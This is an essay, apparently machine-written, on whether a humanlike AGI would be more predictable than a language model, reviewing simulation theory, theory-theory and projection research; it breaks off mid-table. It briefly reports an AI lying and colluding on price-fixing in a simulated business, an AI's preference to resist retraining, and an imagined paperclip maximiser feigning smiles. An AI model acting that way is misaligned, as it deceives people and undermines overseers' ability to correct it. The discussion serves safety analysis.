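# Predicting a humanlike AGI by imagining oneself in its place

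## The argument and the kinds of AI it compares

People often predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's position and asking what they would do. Several writers on artificial intelligence have considered whether this would work for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could figure out and carry out roughly the whole range of tasks that people can. Suppose a company's AGI assistant is reconciling the accounts when it finds payments to a supplier that doesn't seem to exist, and the bank details lead back to the director who gave it the work. Someone at the firm that sold the assistant has to predict what it will do next, so she asks herself what she would do in its place.

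She would probably recheck the figures, because falsely accusing her employer would be humiliating. She would wait a day or two and then speak to a colleague she trusted. After that she might go to the authorities, or she might persuade herself that it was none of her business. She can predict this much without any theory of whistleblowing, by drawing on her own fear of losing a job, her dislike of being an accomplice and her wish for her colleagues to think well of her. Whether her prediction tells her anything about the assistant depends on whether something in the assistant affects its behavior as these feelings affect hers, and that depends on how its builders made it.

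### Brain-like AGI and language models

A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AGI that uses the same main learning and decision algorithms as the human brain. (Older papers call it "neuromorphic AGI".) Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has written a series of posts on the safety of such systems. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* he divides the brain into a large learning system, centred on the cortex, and a set of circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that evolution wired in advance. The learning system starts with almost no useful knowledge and acquires it over a lifetime. The prewired circuits supply reward and aversion, making pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes calls these built-in sources of reward innate drives, and he holds that every human desire, including compassion and the wish for justice, comes from them directly or indirectly.

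On this account, the learning is a form of model-based reinforcement learning. The system builds a model of how the world behaves, uses it to predict the results of different actions, and comes to favour those it expects to bring more reward.

Prewired circuits contain no concept of an invoice, so it is not obvious how they could make someone uneasy about a false one. According to an essay on his work in the magazine *Asterisk*, Byrnes proposes that the link is a layer of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one takes input from the learning system and learns to forecast one innate reaction, such as crying, getting goosebumps or fleeing a predator. Learned patterns that help the forecast stay connected to the predictor, while the connections of other patterns weaken. This is how a scientist can feel shame at a mistake made in front of an admired colleague, although the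 circuits that produce the shame have no representation of scientists or admiration. The unease of someone holding a false invoice would likewise be an innate reaction with learned triggers.

Much of this is conjecture. Even the *Asterisk* essay, which is friendly to Byrnes, calls the theory far from validated in its details. It does have some anatomical support. In a 2023 *Nature* paper that the essay cites, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types lie in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect the specialised wiring to be if the cortex is mainly a general learner. Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, to reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

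The programmers of a brain-like AGI could write any reward function they liked into its source code. Byrnes expects that the wrong one would produce an AGI callously indifferent to human welfare. So a system could learn and decide as a brain does, yet want nothing that any person has ever wanted. A humanlike AGI is a brain-like AGI whose innate drives also resemble people's, including the social drives behind compassion, guilt, pride, spite and the wish for approval.

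A language model gets its abilities differently. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the process and explains why AI assistants behave like people. During pre-training, developers adjust a neural network until it is good at predicting how human writing continues, whether in a novel, a forum quarrel or computer code. During post-training, they give the network dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it further, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. Pre-training alone requires something like a grasp of human motives. Marks and colleagues gave a Claude model that had only been pre-trained the opening of a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. In the finished story, David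 has been after the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference.

Byrnes regards language models and brain-like AGI as "profoundly different algorithm classes". Both learn from reward, which language models receive in post-training, so the difference must lie in where their competence comes from. In his view, language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation, of a kind not found in biology. Training turns observed text directly into behaviour, whereas a person who copies a colleague's manner has some reason for wanting to. A brain-like AGI's behaviour, like a person's, would ultimately come, through learning, from whatever its drives reward.

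Language models exist, but nobody has built a brain-like AGI, and possibly nobody ever will. Experiments on people or language models therefore provide only indirect evidence about such an AGI. Many AI researchers think that sufficiently large language models will do everything a brain-like AGI would do. If they are right, the comparison loses most of its practical interest.

### The argument in five premises

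Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People predict one another largely by simulation: they feed the other person's situation into their own decision-making and read off the result.
2. Simulation works, even in situations that are new to the predictor, when the two minds share the machinery that produces the decision.
3. A humanlike AGI would share that machinery with people.
4. Language models do not share it, so simulation misfires on them.
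5. A system that people can predict in this way is safer than one that they mispredict.

The conclusion is that a humanlike AGI has a safety advantage over a language model, and that the advantage shrinks as the AGI's drives, abilities and circumstances become less human. Byrnes makes a related distinction in *Two paths forward*, where the safety argument is easy for an AGI that is within the human range in every respect and much harder for any other AGI.

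Different writers have made different parts of this argument, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom came close to making all of it in 2014. He gave three reasons for thinking that a detailed simulation of a human brain would be a safer path to AGI than the alternatives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what neuroscience could contribute, summarizes them. Bostrom's leading reason is mutual understanding. People have long experience of other people, so they should be able to reason about a simulated person with the same empathy. His other two reasons are that a simulated person would inherit human motives, and that the need for scanning hardware would make the technology's arrival easier to forecast. These two could be true even if nobody could predict how a simulated brain would behave.

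A brain-like AGI has only the features of the brain that its builders understood well enough to write down, whereas a copied brain keeps everything the original had. Jilk and co-authors argued for brain-like AGI in 2017 because knowledge of human drives would let people anticipate its dangers. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records the objection that such a system might be less safe than an exact copy, because it may lack the copy's safeguards.

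The argument is comparative, so a humanlike system needs only to be safer than whatever would otherwise take its place. This answers some easy objections, including two in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. One is that people may be unable to reason about a simulated brain that runs much faster than their own. The other is that a system that inherits human motives also inherits aggression and the pursuit of power. The assistant with the false invoices might, being humanlike, ask the director for a share. But an accomplice whose behavior people can predict may be easier to guard against than an honest system whose behavior baffles them. The open question in premise 5 is how much easier.

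### Empathic inference, and why its author meant it as a warning

In writing about AI, the first two premises go back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used them to argue for something close to the opposite conclusion. His essay *Humans in Funny Suits*, on the site Read the Sequences, says that a human brain is so complicated that someone without one would need many lifetimes of science to work out its behaviour from outside. Yet people predict each other every day, Yudkowsky argues, because each of them has a human brain to use as a model. To predict what an angry man will do, a person imposes a faint version of his anger and beliefs on their own brain and notices what it is then inclined to do, without computing anything about his neurons. The person predicting need not be angry, and may find the man's beliefs absurd, but can still tell that someone who felt and believed those things would lash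 out. Yudkowsky named this "empathic inference" and described it as "synchronizing gears you don't understand". Philosophers have their own, more detailed account of simulation.

He also explains why people can predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place. Humans reproduce sexually, so the parts of a complex organ have to fit together when two people's genes mix, and a species whose members had wholly different mental designs could not work. Human ancestors also had to model only other human minds in detail, so a method that worked only on humans was good enough.

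Because the method relies on the predictor's own mental machinery, it can't predict a mind that works differently, but it still produces an answer. A person can't feel an unfamiliar emotion just by hearing it described, any more than she can see in four dimensions after someone explains them to her. If she then asks what a creature with that emotion would do, her answer will describe a human in an odd costume, which is where the essay's title comes from. Yudkowsky's favourite real example is natural selection, which builds complicated machines without having any emotions. He recalls that biologists since the 1960s had to struggle to stop their colleagues from reasoning about evolution as if it shared human purposes, and he thought people were making the same error about AI.

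In a companion essay, *Sympathetic Minds*, he adds that an AI would not need to predict people by imitation either. It could hold a model of a person as one hypothesis among others, without putting any part of itself into a matching state. His example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent that takes whatever action it expects to produce the most paperclips. It would learn which human reactions were useful to it and might display a smile to produce them. Someone who tried to predict its behaviour by asking what she would do in its place would get it badly wrong, because she would be drawing on her own reluctance to hurt people.

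Yudkowsky claims that predicting another mind by imagining oneself in its place depends on the two minds working alike. He assumes that an AI will work differently from a human mind, so his argument doesn't count against a humanlike AGI as such. Advocates of humanlike AGI can accept his condition and propose to build an AGI that meets it.

Unaided people plainly have ways to predict one another besides imitation, though Yudkowsky writes as if they had none. An auditor who has watched thirty employees come across irregular accounts can say from their behaviour alone what the thirty-first will probably do. This is theory-based prediction, which relies on learned generalisations about how such agents behave. If people rely on such generalisations more than Yudkowsky allows, a humanlike AGI loses part of its advantage in predictability, since generalisations can in principle come from watching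 any kind of system.

### Motives and mistakes

Premise 2 is about when simulation works, and it does not imply that simulation fails whenever the machinery differs. The claim that simulation misfires on language models therefore needs its own support, and Marks and colleagues give reasons to doubt it. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network. They recommend reasoning instead about the Assistant, a character that the network produces much as an author produces David, and they think post-training mostly refines which character appears. Since the network learned its characters largely from human writing, ordinary psychology should apply, and they call anthropomorphic reasoning about assistants "productive". For instance, someone who knows that Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests can predict that it will also prefer not to undergo retraining that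 would make it comply. A person can predict this by imagining a treatment that would remove her own scruples. In a shorter statement of the theory, Anthropic goes further, saying that humanlike behaviour seems to be the default and that the company would not know how to train an assistant without it.

The same researchers also report errors that no person would make. Language models that can do advanced mathematics have ranked 9.11 above 9.9 and miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, got the sum right in its preliminary reasoning, answered no, and then changed its answer to yes. Marks and colleagues attribute these errors to limited ability. An author who wrongly believes that water boils at 50°C will write characters who believe it too, and a network can likewise portray a humanlike character badly. On the researchers' view, we should expect an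 assistant to have humanlike intentions but not count on it to carry them out as a person would.

If that is right, premise 4 holds much better for the mistakes of language models than for their motives. But the evidence on motives is thinner. It consists largely of the researchers' own experience with their employer's product and findings about how the networks generalise from training and represent characters internally. None of this measures how often people's predictions came true, and the researchers say they are unsure how complete their account is. One of their own experiments points to a gap. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message, written in the user's voice, in which a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with the result that assigned the puzzle 88 per cent of the time,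 and with the other result 1 per cent of the time. Across variants of the test, the version without post-training typically split about evenly. The Assistant was not the speaker in that message, so somebody who reasoned only about the Assistant's character would have had no reason to expect the skew.

People will keep using the method in any case. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how people treat AI systems as if they had minds like their own, then judge the systems' suggestions much as they would a human colleague's. Conversation in ordinary language and decades of science fiction encourage this habit. If the method failed, people could therefore easily miss it, because using the method would still feel like understanding a person.

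### Choices and goals

The woman at the assistant's vendor could be asking for a choice prediction or a goal prediction. Choice prediction means predicting which particular action an agent will take, such as emailing the finance manager on Thursday. Goal prediction means predicting what the agent will try to bring about, such as keeping itself clear of the fraud, without predicting how.

Predicting behaviour from a goal sometimes requires no imitation. Nobody can feel what it is like to want only paperclips, but anyone can predict that a paperclip maximiser will try to get more of them. Marks and colleagues mention a simulated business that Claude Opus 4.6 ran under instructions to maximise profit. Claude colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. Someone who knew only the instructions could have predicted that it would pursue profit. To predict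 price-fixing specifically, she would also have needed to know how much weight Claude would give honesty relative to the instructions, and which opportunities it would notice.

Predicting a choice therefore means predicting the agent's beliefs, the options that occur to it and the errors it is liable to make, as well as its motives. Simulation is attractive because, when two minds share their machinery, imagining oneself in the other's place supplies all of these at once. Even the errors carry over, since the predictor would also misread a column of figures late at night. With a humanlike AGI, simulation could get some of these right and others wrong. An assistant with guilt and a wish for approval much like the predictor's would probably want, as she would, to have no part in the fraud. But she expected it to hesitate for a day or two because she sleeps on things and dreads the conversation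 with her boss. An assistant that thinks many times faster, and has already read every message the director ever sent, might settle its doubts within a minute and write to the auditors.

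## How one mind can predict another by imitating it

Simulation theory is philosophers' account of what the woman at the vendor is doing when she asks what she would do in the assistant's place. Its modern form dates from 1986, when Robert Gordon published *Folk Psychology as Simulation* and Jane Heal published *Replication and Functionalism*. Alvin Goldman took it up in 1989 and defended it at book length in *Simulating Minds* (2006). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) lists David Hume's and Adam Smith's writings on sympathy among the idea's older relatives.

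Gordon, Heal and Goldman all argued against the view, held by most of their colleagues, that people understand one another by unconsciously applying a theory of how minds work. The first two premises of the argument for a humanlike AGI depend on how much of this older view is correct.

### Making a decision without acting on it

Gordon starts with how a person predicts his own behavior. *The Mental Simulation Debate* (Davies 1994) quotes his example, in which he imagines hearing footsteps in the basement and asks what he would do now. He keeps the rest of his beliefs, including that such a noise would be unlikely without an intruder and that an intruder would be awful. An intention then forms in much the way a real one would. To predict someone else, Gordon does the same thing and adjusts for how that person differs from him.

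Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, reject simulation theory but clearly describe the machinery it needs. Everyone has a system that takes in beliefs and desires and produces decisions, which normally pass to the parts of the mind that control action. Suppose a person can disconnect the system from those parts, so that she reaches a decision without acting on it, and can feed it "pretend" beliefs and desires that match another person's. She can then use the resulting decision to predict what the other person will do.

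In the case of the false invoices, the woman at the vendor would pretend to believe that the supplier doesn't exist and that the director who assigned the work is behind the fraud. She would also pretend to want to do the job well and stay out of the fraud. She would then find herself inclined to recheck the figures, and would expect the assistant to do the same.

In Goldman's later version, the predictor produces the pretend state, looks inward to recognise what kind of state it is, and then judges that the other person is in it. Gordon thinks the predictor can skip the inward look, because once she has imagined being the other person, she can find out whether he believes something by asking, from his position, whether it is true.

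Goldman borrowed his best-known example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a car to the airport to catch different flights scheduled to leave at the same time. Traffic delays them, and they arrive half an hour after the scheduled departure. Mr Crane learns that his flight left on time, while Mr Tees learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Kahneman and Tversky asked people which man would be more upset, and nearly all chose Mr Tees.

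A simulation theorist would say that people judge Mr Tees to be more upset than Mr Crane by imagining themselves as each man. Someone who pretends to be Mr Tees thinks about the one red light, or the queue at the door, without which he would have caught his flight, and feels a little of his frustration. Pretending to be Mr Crane produces a duller annoyance, because nothing he could easily have done would have got him onto the plane. Comparing the two feelings gives the answer. A rule that people are upset when they miss flights would not distinguish the two men, since both missed one and both have to find another. Someone relying on rules would need a more specific rule about near misses, and few people remember learning one.

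That is suggestive, but people can follow rules they couldn't state, as speakers of a language do with its grammar. The fact that the question feels like an exercise in imagination doesn't prove much either. Stich and Nichols point out that people asked how many windows their house has usually imagine walking from room to room, counting. But their answer can only come from stored knowledge of the house.

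Gordon also distinguishes between imagining oneself in Mr Tees's situation and imagining being Mr Tees in that situation. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with an acquaintance who is about to vote. A predictor who imagines herself in the polling booth finds candidate A the obvious choice. If she then recalls what her acquaintance has said, how he dresses and what he does for fun, and tries to get into character as an actor would, she may choose candidate B. Simulation theorists think people make no such adjustment by default, but begin to when they notice a relevant difference.

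### Why a similar rope is enough

Someone who wants to know whether a rope will hold a heavy load could calculate its strength from the properties of the fibres and the way they are twisted, or she could cut a length from the same coil and hang the load from it. The second method works even if she doesn't know why ropes break.

Stich and Nichols make the same comparison with a new aeroplane. An engineer can predict its behaviour from a textbook on aerodynamics or by testing a model in a wind tunnel. Building the model requires a little theory, because the engineer has to know which properties to copy. Stich and Nichols add that *imagining* a model in a wind tunnel does not test it. An imagined plane does only what the engineer's knowledge of planes leads her to imagine. Predicting a person is different because the predictor has a real mind to test, her own.

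Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that predicting people by imitating them still relies on a hidden theory. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on his knowledge of physics. He saw no reason why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman answered that the predictor and the other person are relevantly similar, so the predictor can run a process like the other person's, whereas nothing in the predictor works like a bridge.

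Frank Jackson argued in 1999 that if simulation works because people are alike, then anyone who uses it must be assuming that people are alike, and that this assumption is a piece of theory. The encyclopedia gives a good reply. Salt dissolves because of its molecular structure, but dissolving requires no knowledge of chemistry. In the same way, a person can simulate successfully because others are like her without having any opinion about whether they are.

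This reply is enough to explain how people manage to predict one another, but the woman at the vendor also has to decide whether to rely on her prediction. Imitation can work without her knowing why, but to rely on it she needs reason to think that the process she runs in herself resembles the one in the AGI. Other people's processes resemble hers because they are human too. With an AGI, she would have to learn from its builders or from tests whether the resemblance holds. If it doesn't, she is in the same position as Dennett imagining himself as a bridge, and her prediction will depend on whatever she happens to believe about machines.

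She could also give a second copy of the assistant a mock set of accounts with a fake supplier and watch what it does. That is much closer to testing the assistant itself than anything she could do in her head. But it works on any software, including a language model, so it gives a humanlike AGI no special advantage.

### Three conditions for success

The other person's choice depends on what goes into his decision-making and on what the decision-making does with it. Goldman's 1989 paper, which Davies quotes, accordingly gives two conditions under which a simulation will end in the same state as its target. The process that drives the simulation must be the same as the one that drives the target, or relevantly similar, and the two must start from the same or relevantly similar states. A further condition follows from the fact that the predictor's decision-making already has her own beliefs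 and desires in it. So a simulation should succeed when:

1. the predictor and the target reach decisions by the same process;
2. the pretend beliefs and desires match the ones the target really has;
3. the predictor keeps her own beliefs and desires out.

The third condition is separate from the second because the two fail for different reasons, although a stray belief of one's own is a kind of wrong input. A predictor gets the pretend inputs wrong when she doesn't know enough about the other person, and she can correct this by finding out more. But even when she knows what he believes, her own beliefs can still affect her prediction, because keeping them out takes effort.

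Schroeder, in *The Ordinary and Extraordinary Struggle of Social Life*, describes an experiment that shows people doing this. A participant and a "director" sat at a display of boxes, some of which only the participant could see into. The director would ask for, say, the smallest truck, when the smallest one the participant could see was hidden from the director, so the correct choice was the second smallest. On such trials, 51 per cent of children and 21 per cent of adults reached for the wrong object, though all of them had the information they needed to choose correctly. Adults did worse when they had to keep something else in mind at the same time.

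Designing an AGI to be brain-like would at best meet the first condition. Meeting the second would take knowledge of what this particular assistant had read and come to want, which might be hard to get. The third condition concerns the predictor, so no way of building the AGI could guarantee it. The woman at the vendor expected the assistant to hesitate partly because she is afraid of losing her own job. Even if the assistant had every human drive, it might have no job to lose, and she would have to remember to leave that fear out of her prediction.

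A simulation also doesn't have to match its target perfectly. As Stich and Nichols describe the theory, it implies only that the two decisions will often be similar if the systems are similar and the inputs are close. Rough inputs are enough when someone has a strong reason to choose one option, as most people do when their house is on fire. But when the other person finds a decision difficult, a detail that the predictor left out could determine the outcome.

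### The rival view: a learned theory

The older view, usually called the theory-theory, still has many defenders. According to it, everyone knows many generalisations that link what people perceive, believe, want and do. One is that people generally decide to take an action if they believe it will bring about something they want. So if Anna wants a newspaper and believes that the corner shop sells them, she will probably go there. People know this rule tacitly, as they know the grammar of their language.

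Theory-theorists disagree about where this knowledge comes from. Some think children work it out much as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and revising those that fail. Others think much of it is innate and matures as the child grows. On both views, people predict others by applying a theory, though few people's theories are as explicit as the auditor's.

Goldman argued that simulation is the simpler explanation, since people need a decision-making system anyway and can use it to predict others without extra machinery. Stich and Nichols replied that simulation does need extra machinery to disconnect the system from action, feed it pretend inputs and interpret its output as a prediction, and that getting this to work would not be trivial. Theory-theory also needs a mechanism, one for applying stored knowledge, but people must already have one to predict how physical objects will behave.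 Neither side can draw much support from simplicity until somebody builds working models to compare.

Experiments on children seemed at first to favour simulation, but Davies judged in 1994 that both sides could explain the results acceptably. In one story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out, and his mother moves it to the cupboard. Five-year-olds say that he will look in the box, while children between three and four say the cupboard. The younger children may be unable to replace their own belief with a false one when they imagine being Maxi. Or they may know that beliefs guide action but not yet have learned how people come to hold false ones.

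A less famous series of experiments by Heinz Wimmer and his colleagues, which Stich and Nichols describe, is harder for simulation theory to explain. A child and another person look into a container and agree that it holds only chocolate nuts. Out of their sight, the experimenter moves one of the nuts into an opaque bag, then tells them so. Four-year-olds can work out that the bag contains a chocolate nut, but most say that the other person, who has the same information, doesn't know what is in it. By six, most children get it right.

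If the four-year-olds were simulating, it is difficult to see how they could go wrong. They know what the other person saw and heard, and they infer the chocolate nut from that information themselves, so they would only have to repeat the inference. Wimmer and his colleagues concluded that children of this age believe people learn things only by seeing them, and have not yet discovered that people can also learn by inference. This evidence is limited to what young children say about knowledge, and adults predicting a choice may do something else. But it does show people failing to use an ability they have when using it would have given the right answer.

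### The argument from error

Stich and Nichols also use the rope comparison to argue against simulation theory. An engineer who tests a rope will discover its hidden flaws even if she didn't know about them, because the rope will break. Similarly, if people predict others by running their own decision-making, their predictions should reflect the quirks of human decision-making, including quirks nobody has told them about, whereas if they use a theory, they should miss any quirk the theory leaves out.

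They think that people do miss them, and give three examples out of what they say could be dozens:

- Shoppers in a mall examined a row of garments, such as nightgowns, and rated their quality. The garments were identical, but the shoppers strongly preferred the ones on the right. Most people who imagine the situation expect to say that the garments are all much the same and pick one at random.
- Office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some were simply handed a ticket and others chose theirs. When the seller later tried to buy the tickets back, the first group asked for $1.96 on average and the second for $8.67. Stich asked several large classes what they would do, and almost nobody predicted a difference like this.
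- Experimenters convinced people that they were good at telling real suicide notes from fakes, then showed them that the evidence had been invented. The people went on believing in their talent. Most of us would expect them to drop the belief at once.

In *Against Simulation*, Saxe (2005) uses mistakes like these to argue more generally that children and adults have an intuitive theory of how the mind works, comparable to people's untaught ideas about how objects move, and that their errors are the ones we should expect from people using such a theory. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, a reply on behalf of the simulation theorists, notes that simulation theory can explain why people make errors, since any simulation can start from bad inputs, but that it is harder to explain why the errors follow a pattern. In some experiments adults overestimate how rational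 other people are, and in others they underestimate it.

Much of Saxe's criticism concerns simulation by resonance. In the 1990s neuroscientists in Parma found cells in a monkey's brain that fired both when the animal grasped something and when it watched somebody else do so. Goldman and others suggested that such "mirror neurons" let one mind resonate with another. A later paper, *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think* (Saxe, 2009), gives the example of a man who goes to his gym early on a Monday, finds it closed, and remembers that it is a public holiday. Anyone can understand that he had forgotten. But forgetting a holiday can't be seen from the outside and doesn't feel like anything from the inside, so an observer has nothing to resonate with. The example doesn't count against Gordon's kind of simulation, in which the predictor deliberately pretends to believe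 that it is an ordinary Monday.

Simulation theorists usually reply to the argument from error that the simulation process worked but had the wrong inputs. This reply is plausible for the lottery. Each real buyer either chose a ticket or was handed one, and knew nothing of the other group. Stich's students imagined both cases. Anyone comparing the two can tell that a ticket is worth the same either way, and will be embarrassed to ask four times as much for a chosen one. The students may therefore have accurately simulated someone who knew about both groups, rather than a real buyer.

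The suicide-note experiments give simulation theory some further support. Observers who watched the experimenters deceive a participant and then confess went on believing, as the participant did, that the participant had a talent for spotting real notes. The observers had seen the evidence presented and then discredited, instead of reading a sentence about it. Goldman's conditions would lead one to expect this shared belief if the inputs really match.

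Defenders of this reply can blame the inputs for any wrong prediction. To make the reply testable, they would have to say beforehand which inputs matter, and then show that people predict better when they get them. Even a successful reply would be a problem for the argument about AGI. It may rescue simulation as an account of how people predict, but their predictions are still wrong. The woman at the vendor will have only a description of the assistant's situation, much as Stich's students had only a description of a lottery. Even if her mind were identical to the assistant's, she might leave out the detail that determines its decision.

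Heal replies differently, by limiting simulation to cases where one mental state gives a reason for the next. If you want sushi and believe you can order it by calling a certain restaurant, I can imagine being in your position and conclude that you will call. But if you have taken a drug and I want to know how it will affect your mind, imagining that I have taken it won't help, and I need information about the drug. On this view, the garments are no objection. Being on the right is not a reason to prefer a nightgown, so we shouldn't expect simulation to reveal that preference.

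Heal's limit doesn't help with Wimmer's four-year-olds, since working out what is in a bag is the kind of reasoning she thinks people simulate. The limit also removes an advantage that the first section claimed for simulation, that even the predictor's errors would carry over. When a bookkeeper misreads a column of figures because she is tired, the tiredness affects her more like a drug than like a reason. Somebody who is wide awake won't misread the column by pretending to be tired, so she has to know that tired people make such mistakes and allow for it.

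### Hybrid accounts

The errors support different accounts of how people predict one another. People who reach for the wrong truck are letting their own knowledge affect their judgment of someone else's mind, and simulation theorists such as Gordon and Goldman had predicted such mistakes. A theory-theorist can reply that assuming others know what you know is a useful rule of thumb. People who expect others to be too rational, or too selfish, seem to be relying on a general opinion about human nature. A natural conclusion is that people both imagine themselves in another's place and apply general beliefs about how people behave.

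According to the encyclopedia's entry, last revised in 2017, the consensus view is that simulation and theory both play important roles. The entry adds that the evidence doesn't yet establish what those roles are. Otterski's introductory essay *Mindreading* (2026) reports that many simulation theorists now offer hybrid accounts, which combine the two. One of their reasons is that simulation seems to require concepts such as belief and desire, which nobody can use without some understanding of how they are related. There are two main kinds of hybrid. Nichols and Stich defended one in 2003 in which people rely mainly on theory and simulation assists, while Goldman, Heal and others give simulation the larger part.

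The two methods can be mixed within a single prediction. The encyclopedia gives the example of a boy called Jimmy and the rule that he is happy whenever he finds a dollar. If he has just found one, anyone who knows the rule can conclude, without imagining anything, that he is happy. But people can also recognise, without a further list of rules, exceptions in which finding a dollar would leave him indifferent or even upset. They may well do this by putting themselves in his place, in which case they are using simulation to check the theory's result.

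Huntington's disease also provides some evidence, because it damages the brain machinery that produces disgust, among other things. People with the disease have trouble both feeling disgust and recognising it in someone's face, although they can see faces well enough and still know what disgust is. Yet they recognise it normally from other visual cues. Luca Barlassina concluded in 2013 that people use simulation to recognise disgust in faces and something more like a theory to recognise it from other cues. These findings are the most direct evidence that losing the machinery for a mental state makes it harder to recognise that state in others. But recognising disgust in a face is very different from predicting a decision, such as whether an accountant will report a fraud.

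In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1997) no longer thought it useful to ask which side of the simulation debate wins, because people were using the word "simulation" for too many different processes. They proposed sorting the processes more finely and asking about each separately. Anyone who uses simulation theory in an argument about AGI must similarly single out the claim the argument needs, which is that a person who pretends to be in an unfamiliar situation will reach the decision that a similar mind would reach if it were really there.

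### What the dispute decides about a humanlike AGI

If people predict each other mainly by simulation, then they could predict a humanlike AGI in situations that no one has met before. Mr Tees's near miss needn't resemble any that the predictor has heard about, because she can use her own capacity for disappointment to predict how he feels. Likewise, the woman at the vendor wouldn't need to have known any assistant that discovered a fraud. She would need the assistant's decision-making to work like hers, and she would need to know enough about what it believes and wants.

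If people predict others mostly by using a learned theory, then a humanlike AGI is easier to predict because people have long experience of human beings, and only as far as that experience extends. They have seen how employees behave when they find something wrong in the accounts, but not how an employee behaves who can read ten years of email before replying to the first message, so their generalisations might mislead them there. A theory can still apply beyond the cases it came from, as aerodynamics does when somebody designs a new plane. The generalisation about wants and beliefs applies to anything that has them, whatever it is made of.

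On this view, people could also learn a language model's habits by watching it, as they learn the habits of dogs, which would reduce the humanlike AGI's advantage in predictability. If theory of mind is mostly innate, observation would correct it less easily, and it would still fit a humanlike AGI better than other kinds of AI.

On a hybrid account like Heal's, one could simulate the assistant's reasons for writing to the auditors, but not the effect of working for a month without a break or a tendency to favour whichever explanation it read last. However, a brain-like AGI that learned and decided as people do might well have many of the quirks that psychologists have documented in humans, such as asking a higher price to sell a lottery ticket it chose itself. Its makers could then look these quirks up, although hardly any of the makers would have predicted them by imagining themselves in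 its place.

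## How accurately people predict other people

Psychologists can check people's predictions of one another without knowing how people make them. Most of this work concerns projection, which is letting one's own choice shape one's prediction of someone else's. Anyone who simulates another person without adjusting for the differences between them will project. Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020) define projection as inferring from one's own type that another person is more likely to share it than one would otherwise have thought, which covers both sound and mistaken inferences. Most psychologists long assumed that projection was a mistake, until Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that it often isn't.

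### One's own choice as evidence

Suppose the woman at the vendor has no idea what share of employees would report a fraud. She considers every share from none to all equally likely, so her expectation is one half. Then she asks herself what she would do and finds that she would report it. Because she is an employee too, her own answer is one observed case.

That case makes low shares less likely. A randomly chosen employee would be a reporter one time in ten if 10 per cent of employees would report, and nine times in ten if 90 per cent would. By Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, she should therefore weight each possible share p by p itself. Her new expectation is the integral of p² from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of p over the same range, which is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

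This is the simplest case of Laplace's rule of succession. After M cases of one kind and N of the other, the expected probability that the next case will be of the first kind is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) (Arbital, *Laplace's Rule of Succession*). The estimate starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one case, 3/4 after two that agree and 4/5 after three, so the first case changes it more than any later one. Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016), in *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, mention another argument by Dawes, that anyone who ignores a sample of one would have to ignore a sample of any size. They add that his reasoning matters most when the predictor has little other information.

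On these assumptions, the woman will be right two times in three if she predicts that another employee will do as she would, compared with half the time if she guessed blindly. If she knew the true share, she could always predict the more common choice, and she would be right three times in four, averaged over all possible shares. She would then learn nothing more from her own choice.

A person's own choice is evidence about someone else's only because both choices come from the same source. Vanberg's argument in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect* requires that the traits behind people's choices come from a distribution that is unknown but common to all of them. Someone who tastes an unfamiliar food can then treat her own reaction as evidence of how other members of her species or culture will react. In Vanberg's simplest model, a fraction p of people lean one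 way, and nobody knows which way. The chance that another person leans the same way as the predictor is p² + (1 − p)². If three quarters of people lean the same way, the chance is 62.5 per cent. If people split evenly, it is 50 per cent, and her own leaning doesn't help her predict theirs.

An AGI might not belong to the same population as the woman. Let q be the probability that it does, for the decision she has in mind, and suppose that otherwise its choice is a coin flip as far as she can tell. Her prediction that it will choose as she would is then

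q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/2 = 1/2 + q/6.

If q is 1, the prediction is 2/3, the same as for another person. If q is 0.5, it is 7/12, about 58 per cent. If q is 0, it is 1/2, and she has learned nothing about the assistant by imagining herself in its place. Nobody knows what q would be for a brain-like AGI. It would depend on what the builders put in, and it could vary between decisions, since an assistant might share a person's curiosity but not her fear of dismissal.

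The coin flip is a generous assumption, because projecting onto an alien mind could be less accurate than chance. A system that lacked some human motive, for example, might reliably do the opposite of what she would do.

### False consensus

Dawes was replying to research that grew out of four Stanford studies, reported in Ross, Greene and House's *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). In the first, 320 students each read one of four short stories that ended in a choice. They estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, then said which they would choose themselves. In the last study, 80 students faced a real choice when an experimenter asked them to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". They could refuse and still get their course credit.

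The table gives results from three of the stories and from both versions of the sandwich board. All the figures are percentages.

| Choice | Students who made it | Estimate by those who made it | Estimate by those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a supermarket use a filmed remark in an advertisement (imagined) | 66 | 76 | 57 |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group (imagined) | 80 | 67 | 46 |
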